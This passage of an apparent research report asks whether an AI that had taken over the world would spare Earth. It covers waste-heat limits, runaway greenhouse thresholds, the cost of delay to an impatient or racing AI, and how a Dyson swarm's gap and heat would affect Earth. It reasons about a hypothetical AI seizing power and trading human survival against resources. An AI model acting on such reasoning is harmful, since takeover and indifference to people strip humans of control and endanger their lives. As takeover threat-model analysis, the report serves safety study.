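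An AI that could still lose has more reason to accept such an offer, but it would have to trust people to pay. A deal in which the AI promised to leave people a reserve later would be much weaker. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that an AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. If they are right, people should bargain only for things the AI can deliver before it takes over.

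## How much industry Earth can hold before it overheats, and what waiting costs

Christiano thinks people are in more danger from rapid industrial growth wrecking Earth's climate than from a Dyson swarm taking their sunlight, which would happen much later. He gives little argument for this, but the likely order of events supports him. Factories, mines, power stations and ports are all on Earth, so an AI that had just taken over would have to start there.

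Industrial growth would also take farmland and fresh water and pollute the air. Better technology could reduce most of that damage, but the energy that industry uses would still end up as heat.

### Earth's heat balance

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 239 watts for each square metre of its surface. Its temperature holds roughly steady because it radiates about as much back to space. Energy from coal, uranium or fusion fuel adds to the heat Earth must radiate. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this addition at about 0.04 watts per square metre today. The greenhouse gases that people have emitted trap about 2.7 watts per square metre.

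Suppose AI-run industry raised waste heat to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about sixty times present world energy use, which six doublings would more than supply. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the resulting warming, with today's values filled in, is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/239)^¼ − 1],

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre and 288 kelvin is Earth's present average temperature. The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. With Q at 2.4, the warming is 0.7 °C.

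The formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. A common estimate that includes feedbacks is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms Earth by 3 °C. If waste heat causes the same warming per watt, 2.4 watts per square metre would warm Earth by about 1.8 °C (calculated here). Balbi and Lingam accept that their formula probably underestimates the warming. For the 1.2 watts per square metre projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36 °C, whereas a climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

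They also collect estimates of how much warming life could stand. Models in which extinctions spread from one species to others that depend on it suggest that a rapid rise of 6 °C could collapse global biodiversity. A rise of 12 °C could make large parts of the planet too hot for people and most other mammals. The table shows how much waste heat would cause each rise, and how many times energy use would have to double from its present level to produce that heat (doublings calculated here).

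| Warming | Heat needed without feedbacks | Doublings | Heat needed with feedbacks | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 W/m² | 9.0 | 8 W/m² | 7.6 |
| 12 °C | 42 W/m² | 10.0 | 16 W/m² | 8.6 |

The feedback columns assume that each extra watt warms Earth by the same amount at any temperature, which is doubtful for temperature rises this large. But a twofold error in the heat changes the answer by only one doubling.

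### The runaway greenhouse

Above some limit, extra heat would make Earth keep warming instead of settling at a slightly higher temperature. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain why in *The Runaway Greenhouse*. Normally a warmer surface sends more radiation to space, which brings the planet back into balance. In a very hot, wet atmosphere, water vapour blocks radiation from below, and the radiation that escapes comes from a high layer whose temperature hardly changes as the ground gets hotter. If Earth takes in more heat than that layer can emit, the surface keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the ground is at about 1,400 kelvin, hot enough to glow.

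*Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) finds that an atmosphere saturated with water vapour can radiate at most about 282 watts per square metre to space. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated from within by their stars' gravity, gives a published range of 280 to 310 for this limit. It also treats heat from inside a planet as equivalent to absorbed sunlight, so industrial heat should count in the same way. Earth now absorbs about 239 watts per square metre of sunlight, which is 43 below the 282 limit. That gap is about 1,100 times the heat people now release, so industrial heat would close it after about ten doublings, or just under eleven if the limit is 310 (calculated here).

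In the real atmosphere, dry air over the subtropics lets extra heat escape. Leconte and colleagues included this effect in a three-dimensional climate model and found that the runaway began when average sunlight rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre. Earth now reflects about 30 percent of its sunlight, so this corresponds to absorbing about 24 more watts per square metre, before counting the extra sunlight absorbed as ice melts. By that measure, nine doublings would be enough (calculated here). The published work therefore implies a threshold of roughly nine to eleven doublings.

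Goldblatt and Watson think carbon dioxide alone almost certainly couldn't cause a full runaway greenhouse effect. Waste heat is different because it adds directly to the energy Earth must emit, as a brighter Sun would.

Earth would be unliveable long before an AI's industry boiled the oceans, an outcome writers on this subject often mention. In Leconte and colleagues' simulations, land surfaces reached about 100 °C while the oceans were still liquid. Heating and evaporating all the seawater would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. To do it within a year, industry would need to release about a thousand times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun (calculated here).

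### How quickly industry could double

World energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since the start of the industrial era, which doubles it every 35 years. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in the next 350 years. Balbi and Lingam find that even at 1 percent a year, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of the growth.

Data centres produce a very small part of this heat so far. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, quotes their estimate that AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, which is about what all data centres used, and their result that growth of 15 percent a year would bring the surface to that temperature in 67 years.

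Earth would approach boiling only if all the world's energy use grew that fast, so that result can't describe data centres alone. Data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, or about 50 gigawatts. Growth at that rate for 67 years would multiply this about 22,000 times. They would then release 1.1 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat, close to the 1 percent level that causes a degree or two of warming (calculated here).

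Factories that build more factories could grow much faster than that. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how much faster in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI and robots do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. He uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, plus the equipment each one needs, to calculate how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything.

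If labour were free, industry would double about every 1.1 years at the rate American factories run today. Binder then accounts for the cost of robots and computers, the need to mine poorer ores and replace fossil fuels, and the time it takes to finish buildings. Running factories around the clock would offset much of this. He estimates a final doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, or 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume part of the output.

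At the faster pair of rates, six doublings would take about four to seven years and ten would take about seven to twelve (calculated here). This assumes that energy use grows in step with output and that AI-run industry starts at the size of today's world economy. If it started at 1 percent of that size, it would first need between six and seven extra doublings. Binder also expects the US economy to take several years to shift from services and consumer goods to the machinery and metals that fast growth requires.

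Better technology could greatly shorten these times. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought discuss the case for industry that doubles every week. They describe three stages, in which AIs first direct human workers, then run factories that can copy themselves, and finally build things atom by atom. At one doubling a week, industry the size of today's would reach the runaway threshold in about ten weeks. The weekly figure is much more speculative than Binder's, because nobody has built a factory that copies itself without human help.

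Very rapid growth might heat Earth less if the AI left soon afterwards, because the oceans would have less time to warm. Suppose industry doubled ten times and then shut down. If it doubled every year, the total heat released would be enough to warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by about 6 °C. If it doubled every week, the figure would be about 0.1 °C. Both figures are calculated here and ignore heat lost to space in the meantime. The danger comes from industry that stays on Earth near its peak size or keeps growing there.

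### Where the energy would come from

Fossil fuels couldn't supply growth on this scale for long. The world's proven coal reserves, about a trillion tonnes, would run an industry sixty times the present size for seven or eight months (calculated here). Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. He adds that coal could supply a good deal of growth, but that burning it on a large scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An AI that relied on coal in its first years could therefore do serious damage long before waste heat mattered.

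Solar panels on the ground would heat Earth less than fuel does, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the planet anyway. They add heat mainly by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam show that perfect black panels would add only about 30 percent as much heat as the same amount of energy from fuel. But panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover all of Earth's land and sea to produce about 900 times present energy use, a little under ten doublings (calculated here). An industry powered by solar panels on the ground would therefore take over farms and forests before it overheated them.

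With fusion, heat rather than fuel would limit industry on Earth. Fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater would release thousands of times the energy needed to boil the oceans (calculated here). No power station runs on fusion yet, but an AI that worked out how to build one could overheat Earth without using resources from space.

### Ways to limit the heat

An AI that wanted to keep Earth liveable could cap its industry there. If it limited waste heat to 0.1 percent of absorbed sunlight, people and machines could use six times as much energy as the world does now, and the warming would be about 0.2 °C even with feedbacks (calculated here). A cap would work quickly because the heating stops when the machines stop, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But the AI would give up any growth on Earth beyond the cap, and it would have to enforce the cap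 for as long as the reserve lasted.

The AI could keep growing if it moved its industry off the planet before reaching the cap. Energy it captured and used in space would not heat Earth's surface, though power beamed down from space would heat Earth just as fuel does. To move early, the AI would have to build mines, refineries and factories that worked in space while it still had relatively little industry. It might also have to launch large amounts of equipment through the atmosphere that people breathe.

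Another option is to shade the planet. Blocking 1 percent of Earth's sunlight would offset waste heat equal to 1 percent of what it absorbs. A shade about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun, where it could stay in line with the planet, would need to cover about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Mongolia (calculated here). Goldblatt and Watson also consider reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, but conclude that the particles would not stay up long enough to give lasting protection. They worry that shades in space would need too much maintenance. That would be less of a problem for an AI with a large industry in space, but people would then depend on the AI to keep the shade working.

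Shading also reduces the light that plants need. Offsetting the 43 watts per square metre that would otherwise cause a runaway would mean blocking about 18 percent of Earth's sunlight. Where light limits plant growth, harvests and forests might lose a similar share, though drier places might lose less. About half the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths that plants don't use for photosynthesis, so a shade that blocked only those could prevent much of the loss. It would still change winds and rainfall, because it would alter how sunlight heats the air, sea and ground.

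Shading Earth would delay overheating only briefly if industry kept growing exponentially. Even if the AI blocked all the sunlight, the 282-watt limit would allow only about 6.6 times as much industrial heat as it would without shading, which is less than three more doublings (calculated here). At Binder's rates, the AI would use up that extra capacity in two to four years, and people on Earth would be living in the dark. So shading could correct a small excess of heat, but an AI that meant to keep growing would still have to leave Earth.

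### How long sparing Earth would delay an AI

An AI that didn't care about people would also have to move to space eventually, because it too would run out of room on Earth. Sparing the planet would therefore cost it only the difference between growing in space and growing on the ground for a few more doublings. If it gave up n doublings on Earth, and each took Tₑ there and Tₛ in space, the delay would be

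n × (Tₛ − Tₑ).

Suppose the AI gave up eight doublings of industry on Earth and did them in space instead, where each took a quarter longer. It would lose two years if industry on Earth doubled every year, or two weeks if it doubled every week (calculated here). If sunlight in space let industry grow as fast there as on Earth, the AI would lose no time. If it didn't yet know how to make computer chips or robots in space, it could lose much more.

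This may explain much of the disagreement over the length of the delay. Christiano expects about a month, but says it would be only hours or days on views like those of Yudkowsky and Soares, which he finds implausible. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives a figure close to Christiano's month for keeping people alive, though he thinks leaving Earth undamaged would require a larger sacrifice from the AI. If Binder's growth rates are right and technology improves little, a delay of a year or two looks more realistic.

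### What the delay would cost

For an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, the main loss from waiting is the galaxies that move out of reach. Ord puts the radius of the reachable universe at 16.5 billion light years, measured as if space had stopped expanding today, and this radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable volume lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ (calculated here). This fits Ord's figure of about three galaxies lost a year if roughly 17 billion are now within reach.

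A month's delay would therefore lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it could otherwise reach. Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years. A year's delay falls well inside that range, and would lose less than the billionth of resources that Greenblatt gives as a probable ceiling for sparing Earth.

Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. The Sun has about five billion years left, so one year uses up about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its remaining time, which is close to the share of galaxies lost in a year. Many other stars will last far longer, so including this loss would at most roughly double the total. The loss of galaxies depends on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model, and if the expansion stopped accelerating, the AI could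 lose much less by waiting.

These tiny fractions are the basis for the claim that slight concern would be enough to save Earth. They apply to an AI that is perfectly patient, has no rivals and is in no danger while it waits.

### Impatience and risk

An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting. Economists often measure impatience with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. At 1 percent a year, a rate many economists would consider modest for people, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything the AI hoped to gain by about 0.08 percent. That is more than 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. For a month's delay to reduce the value by less than a billionth, the AI's discount rate would have to be below about 0.000001 percent a year (calculated here).

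Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place. If a takeover takes years, much of what an impatient AI wants will have lost its value by the time it wins. Such an AI should also be more willing to accept a deal with its developers. This seems right for strong impatience, but a discount rate of a thousandth of a percent a year would barely reduce the value of a takeover that took ten years. At that rate, the AI would still lose about a millionth of the value by waiting a month.

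Danger, like impatience, would give the AI a reason not to wait. If delay exposed it to even a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing everything to a rival, the expected loss would be more than 5,000 times the loss from galaxies the delay put out of reach (calculated here). An AI that had secured the world might face less risk than this, but it would have to start sparing Earth soon after the takeover, when its control was newest.

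### Racing between AIs

An AI with competitors could lose even more by waiting. Suppose two AIs have equal industries, each expects a share of space proportional to the size of its industry, and one pauses while the other keeps growing. The table shows how much of its expected gains the paused AI would lose (calculated here).

| Delay | One patient AI | One AI with a 1% discount rate | One of two rivals, doubling yearly | One of two rivals, doubling weekly |
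|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08% | 3% | 91% |
| A year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | 33% | nearly everything |

An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would not accept any of the losses in the last two columns. Binder gives a similar example in which two countries start equal and could each grow at 80 percent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has twice the output of the second after two years. In an interview with Forethought, he also discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to keep growth low.

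An AI that limited its own industry couldn't protect Earth alone, since its rivals could still build enough to overheat the planet. Greenblatt points out that rapid expansion would happen if even some of the AIs wanted it, unless the AIs agreed to limit it or the others stopped them by force.

An agreement would reduce the loss from waiting almost to the level in the table's first column, because if every AI waited a month, none would fall behind the others. It would be fairly easy to check, because anyone with a satellite could measure how much heat industry on Earth gave off. But the AIs would still have to trust one another not to use the pause to prepare weapons or build faster elsewhere, and the weaker side might refuse a limit that locked in its disadvantage.

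## Whether Earth could keep its light and temperature beside a Dyson swarm

An AI that moved its industry into space early enough would avoid overheating Earth from the ground, but the collectors it built around the Sun could still darken or heat the planet. A swarm closer to the Sun than Earth would block its sunlight unless the AI left a gap, while a swarm farther out would instead radiate heat back towards Earth. Both cases apply only while the Sun survives, and an AI might eventually take it apart for material.

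There is some reason to expect a swarm close to the Sun. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) finds that a small, very hot swarm is generally the best way to get the most work or computing out of a limited mass of collectors. Sunlight is stronger near the Sun, so each collector has more energy to use.

### Turning Mercury into collectors

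Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, about 80 million times Earth's surface. Spreading half of Mercury's mass over it would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample and expect that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiff struts, would be enough. By this report's calculation, the film alone would use about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, so an AI could surround the Sun without dismantling most of the planet.

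They assume that a third of the light falling on the collectors reaches Mercury as useful power, and that a tenth of this power goes into launching material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules a kilogram. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts, so in a year it could lift enough material to make about 130 more square metres (calculated here). The main limit on growth is the five years they allow for turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit. With that delay, the swarm's area would double roughly every eight months once growth became steady.

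Most of the dimming would therefore come at the end. If the AI left no gap and spread its collectors evenly, Earth would have lost 1 percent of its sunlight about four and a half years before the swarm was complete, and 10 percent a little over two years before. It would still have half its sunlight eight months before the end (calculated here).

*Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher 2026), a forum post about what advanced AI could mean for wild animals, gives a similar timetable. Sunlight stays almost unchanged through year 27 of construction, is a few percent lower in year 28, and falls fastest in the last two or three years. But the 31 years in Armstrong and Sandberg's model is the time needed to remove Mercury's material. If the last of that material then took five years to process, the darkest period would come about five years later than in Drescher's timetable.

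### How large a gap Earth would need

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky says that a hole in a Dyson shell for Earth would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's income. That is the right share for the light that lands on Earth, but the hole would have to be much larger than that, because every spot on Earth's daylit side receives light from the Sun's whole disc. Collectors would have to stay out of a tapering path that is 1.39 million kilometres wide at the Sun and about 12,800 kilometres wide at Earth.

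Let S and E be the radii of the Sun and Earth, d the distance between them, and r the swarm's distance from the Sun. The radius of the clear path where it passes through the swarm is

ρ = S(1 − r/d) + E(r/d).

A gap in the swarm that moves with Earth takes up ρ²/4r² of the swarm's area, where ρ is the gap's radius and r is the swarm's distance from the Sun. A band kept clear all the way around the swarm, so that Earth has light all year, takes up ρ/r. For a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap is about 858,000 kilometres across, more than twice the distance from Earth to the Moon.

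| Distance of the swarm from the Sun | Gap that moves with Earth | Band clear all year |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74% |
| Venus's distance | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18% |
| Nine-tenths of Earth's distance | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06% |
| Any distance, if the Sun were a point | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.004% |

The last row, like the others, is this report's own calculation, and it matches Drescher's estimates of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a moving gap and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for a band. Those estimates treat the Sun as a point. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth, a gap of that size at Mercury's distance would admit only about a thirty-thousandth of Earth's normal sunlight, roughly a dozen times the brightness of a full moon. The narrow band would admit less than 1 percent of normal sunlight.

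The difference matters for the view that slight concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare Earth. A gap at Mercury's distance lets out 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, or about 14,000 billionths. An AI willing to give up only one billionth of its energy wouldn't leave such a gap unless it could recover most of the light that escaped.

It could recover that light with more collectors farther out, because nearly all of the light would miss Earth. At Earth's distance, the light would cover a circle about 4.4 million kilometres across. Collectors filling that circle, apart from Earth's own shadow, would cut the loss back to Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. They would need about 0.04 percent as much area as the main swarm, but each would receive on average about a twenty-sixth of the light that a collector near Mercury's orbit does (calculated here). They would also have to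 be well behind Earth and shed their heat away from it, or they would warm its night side.

### Keeping the gap clear

Drescher suggests two ways to protect Earth's light. The simpler is to leave the year-round band empty so that no collector ever crosses the line between the Sun and Earth. Apart from the band's width, the problem with this plan is that no collector in a free orbit can stay out of the band. Every orbit around the Sun, including Earth's, lies in a plane that passes through the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every circuit, and one on an untilted orbit never leaves it.

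Sunlight exerts a slight pressure, which could hold a very light collector in place without an orbit. For this to work, even a perfect mirror would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre (calculated here). Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are about 2,500 times heavier than that, and their bare film alone would be about five times too heavy.

Drescher also suggests fitting the collectors with sensors and thrusters so that they can move out of the way. With a gap 858,000 kilometres wide, some would have to move more than 400,000 kilometres to the side, so turning them would be easier. A thin panel turned edge-on to Earth would block almost none of the sunlight headed there. A panel at Mercury's distance from the Sun, orbiting in Earth's plane, would pass between Earth and the Sun every 116 days and would need to stay turned for about six and a half hours each time (calculated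 here). Wright and colleagues had already described Dyson swarms made of steerable collectors, which could cover a varying share of a star.

The AI would have to steer its collectors anyway to stop them from hitting one another. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), an article on work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, explains that a swarm needs collectors moving in many directions to cover a whole star, and that only a limited number of belts can fit without crossing. Two collectors at Mercury's distance could collide at tens of kilometres a second. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is manageable, since others have published workable sets of orbits and the collectors would have plenty of energy for small corrections. If they are right, making the collectors turn aside for Earth would add little to the control system the swarm already needed.

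### Mirrors and lamps

The AI could also close the gap and light Earth some other way. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) considers people living on the outside of a closed shell, who would need artificial lighting or light pipes. Mirrors inside the swarm could concentrate sunlight through a narrow opening, and mirrors outside could spread it out again on its way to Earth.

Lighting the whole planet with lamps would take about as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about half of it at wavelengths plants can use. Lamps that turned half their power into those wavelengths would therefore also need about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, the same 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Lighting only cropland, about 3 percent of Earth's surface, would take about a thirtieth of that (calculated here).

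According to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, wild plants, plankton, crops, pastures, timber forests and solar panels store or use only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs. Plants would need more than that to live, because a leaf captures only a small part of the light that falls on it. Much of the remaining sunlight heats the land and sea and drives the winds and rain, so an AI that supplied only the light plants need would also have to replace that heat.

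The forum question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* asks how badly off Earth would be if a moderately "nice" AI left it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into a swarm. The post reports a reply that an AI that nice could probably redirect sunlight to Earth as well. The figures for light support this, since every method described so far would take a tiny share of the Sun's output, but heat is harder to deal with.

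### Whether Earth would freeze

Drescher expects that a swarm with no gap would end photosynthesis and let Earth cool towards the temperature of deep space. The surface would then freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. Photosynthesis would certainly end, but whether Earth froze would depend on what happened to the swarm's waste heat.

A swarm would have to release nearly all the energy it captured as waste heat. If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much power as it now gets from the Sun. This power would arrive as infrared, because the collectors, at about 360 °C, would be too cool to glow visibly (calculated here).

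Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it but very little infrared. If the same power arrived as infrared from the swarm, Earth would absorb about 340 watts per square metre instead of 239. Without any greenhouse effect, its average temperature would then be about 5 °C (calculated here), compared with 15 °C today with the greenhouse effect.

The actual temperature could be higher or lower. The greenhouse effect depends on sunlight passing through the air and warming the ground, but water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of the swarm's infrared before it got there. Air high in the atmosphere could then radiate much of that heat back to space, so 340 watts per square metre might not start a runaway greenhouse even though it is above the limit of 282. Working out how warm the ground would get would take a climate model, but an even supply of waste heat wouldn't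 leave Earth close to the temperature of deep space.

The swarm would leave Earth dark, because less than a ten-billionth of the power in its infrared would be at wavelengths plants can use. It would appear as a black disc about 46 degrees across, more than eighty times as wide as the Sun looks now. Forests, crops and plankton would die, followed by nearly everything that feeds on them. People could survive only on food grown under lamps or made without plants.

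Earth would freeze if the swarm's heat went elsewhere. If a third of the swarm's energy left without reaching Earth, the average temperature on the same simple calculation would be about −22 °C, and if two-thirds did, it would be about −62 °C. If none of it reached Earth, only heat from the planet's interior would warm the surface, keeping it at about −240 °C.

The surface would freeze about as quickly as Drescher suggests, because Earth radiates enough heat to cool the top 70 metres of the ocean to freezing in less than a year. The deep ocean would take tens of thousands of years to freeze solid, rather than centuries, because ice conducts heat slowly (both times calculated here).

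An AI probably wouldn't send away that much energy by launching probes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching probes with 30-gram payloads to every galaxy within reach would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. The AI could freeze Earth more easily by pointing its radiators away from Earth.

### Keeping the heat away from Earth

Even with a gap in the swarm to let sunlight through, Earth would still be exposed to the swarm's heat. If the AI left Earth its full sunlight and the rest of the swarm radiated evenly, Earth would receive about twice as much power as it does now, from sunlight and the swarm's infrared combined. The table shows how much power Earth would absorb from a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, in watts per square metre averaged over the planet (calculated for this report).

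| What the AI does | Sunlight | Infrared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swarm | 239 | 0 | 239 |
| No gap, heat radiated evenly | 0 | 340 | 340 |
| Gap for Earth, heat radiated evenly | 239 | 340 | 579 |
| Gap for Earth, heat sent elsewhere | 239 | 0 | 239 |
| No gap, heat sent elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 579 watts per square metre, Earth's average temperature would be about 45 °C even without a greenhouse effect, and much higher with one. Of the four swarms, only the one that both leaves a gap and sends its heat elsewhere would keep Earth as it is. Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers only the light, so it leaves out part of what sparing Earth would require.

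A Dyson swarm would affect Earth's temperature long before it was complete. A swarm that captured 1 percent of the Sun's light but left a gap for Earth would add about 3.4 watts of infrared per square metre, a little less than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If it left no gap, Earth would gain the same infrared but lose 2.4 watts of sunlight per square metre, so it would probably still warm slightly (calculated here).

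The AI could limit the heat reaching Earth by laying its radiators parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit, so that they were edge-on to Earth and shed their heat to the north and south. But if it used the same area of radiator to send heat into only half the sky, the radiators would have to run about 19 percent hotter. Engines get less work out of sunlight when they shed heat at a higher temperature, and an ideal engine would lose about 2 percent of its output (calculated here), more than a thousand times the loss from the gap. The AI could avoid this loss by building more radiators, but that would take more material.

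Another solution is a filter between Earth and the swarm that lets sunlight through and reflects infrared, as the coatings on some windows do. It could sit near the point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun. To cover the whole swarm as seen from Earth, it would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres across, with an area about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's (calculated here). Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023) explains, for a much smaller shade, that this point isn't stable and that sunlight would push on the structure, so it would need thrust to stay in position. Any light the filter blocked by mistake would dim Earth.

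An AI could combine the swarm's heat with lamps instead. Lamps that gave Earth normal amounts of the light plants use would add about 120 watts per square metre after reflection. The swarm would have to supply about another 120, roughly a third of what it would send if it radiated evenly (calculated here). Earth could have about the right total amount of light and heat without any direct sunlight, but the winds and rain would change because infrared warms the air more and the ground less than sunlight does.

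All of these methods take a small share of the Sun's output or of the material in a full swarm, but they require deliberate design, so an indifferent AI would not carry them out by accident. An AI that wanted to spare Earth could probably do it with a few hundred-thousandths of its resources, and with much less if it recovered the light that missed the planet and made the filter very thin. That could be too much for an AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources.

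### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

If the collectors were farther from the Sun than Earth, they could never pass between the two, so the AI wouldn't need to leave a gap. But the Sun would heat the collectors, and they would radiate some of that heat inward.

Ian Marius Peters, a solar-energy researcher in Germany, studied how swarms made of solar panels would affect Earth's temperature. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports his result that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 °C. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) also describes a compromise: a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond the orbit of Mars, that would turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

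A simple calculation gives about the same warming for a complete swarm just beyond Earth's orbit. A closed black sphere must radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer face, and its inner face, at the same temperature, radiates just as strongly inward. Each square metre of Earth's surface therefore receives an extra 1,361/R² watts, where R is the sphere's distance from the Sun as a multiple of Earth's. Balbi and Lingam's formula for warming by industrial heat, which leaves out climate feedbacks, then gives 140 °C of warming when R is 1.2. A complete sphere at Peters's distance of 2.13 would still warm Earth by about 65 °C (calculated here).

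Coating the inside of a complete sphere with a material that radiates poorly wouldn't solve this problem. Such a material also reflects well, so infrared would build up inside to the same level. To add no more than 2.4 watts per square metre, which would eventually warm Earth by a little under 2 °C with feedbacks, the sphere would have to be about 24 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, beyond Uranus. It would need nearly 4,000 times the collector area of a swarm at Mercury's distance (calculated here).

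The partial swarm does better because heat can escape between the collectors. According to an article in pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of a sphere, so the 4 percent is the share turned into electricity, about 18 percent of the light the panels catch. Peters assumed that the panels' sunward side would be a grey body, which absorbs and emits only part of the radiation a black surface would. A black layer on the outer side would shed most of the heat away from the Sun. If both sides radiated equally, the partial swarm would add about 27 watts per square metre to Earth's heat, warming it by about 8 °C before feedbacks (calculated here).

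Peters told pv magazine that the relevant questions could be answered using conservation of energy, which suggests that he left out climate feedbacks. Warming Earth by 3 °C without feedbacks takes about 10 watts per square metre. If each of those watts had the same effect as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide, Earth would eventually warm by nearly 8 °C (calculated here). So the figure of under 3 °C may be too low, though the infrared might warm the ground less than the same amount of trapped heat. Peters says that an AI or anyone else who built such a swarm would need some way to control the planet's temperature.

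 He compares the problem with the difficulty people now have in limiting global warming.

His case against building closer to the Sun depends mainly on the use of solar cells, which become less efficient as they get hotter. Even at Earth's distance, a complete sphere would reach about 400 kelvin (127 °C) and could turn at most 25 percent of the light into electricity. Armstrong and Sandberg's design avoids this loss of efficiency by using mirrors to concentrate sunlight on heat engines, which work well at high temperatures. An AI that used heat engines would not have this reason to build beyond Earth's orbit.

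The partial swarm would also need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon, spread in a layer about as thick as today's solar cells. Rock is only about a fifth silicon, so the AI would have to process roughly as much rock as there is in Mars (calculated here). With a similar mass of collectors, Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply about eight times as much useful power as the partial swarm.

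An AI that built only Peters's partial swarm would therefore give up most of the energy it could have had. It would do that only if it cared a great deal about Earth or had little use for more energy. An AI that cared only slightly about Earth would do better to build close to the Sun, leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and direct its waste heat away from Earth.

### How exact the protection would have to be

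A small loss of sunlight would change Earth's climate. Centauri Dreams reports, from the physicist Greg Matloff's work on sunshades, that blocking 1.5 percent of sunlight would lower Earth's effective temperature by 1 °C. This is the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, about 255 kelvin. Climate feedbacks would eventually cool the ground by more than that. The table uses the same feedback estimate as before, 3 °C for every 3.9 watts per square metre (calculated here).

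| Lasting loss of sunlight | Eventual cooling | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 °C | The Sun's output varies by about this much over its 11-year cycle |
| 1.5% | 2.8 °C | About twice the warming people have caused so far |
| 3% | 5.5 °C | About as much colder as the last ice age |

Ice would greatly amplify the cooling from larger losses of sunlight. Climate models with today's continents suggest that the oceans would freeze over completely if sunlight fell by somewhere between 6 and 9 percent. Once ice covered the oceans, it would reflect so much light that restoring the missing sunlight might not melt it.

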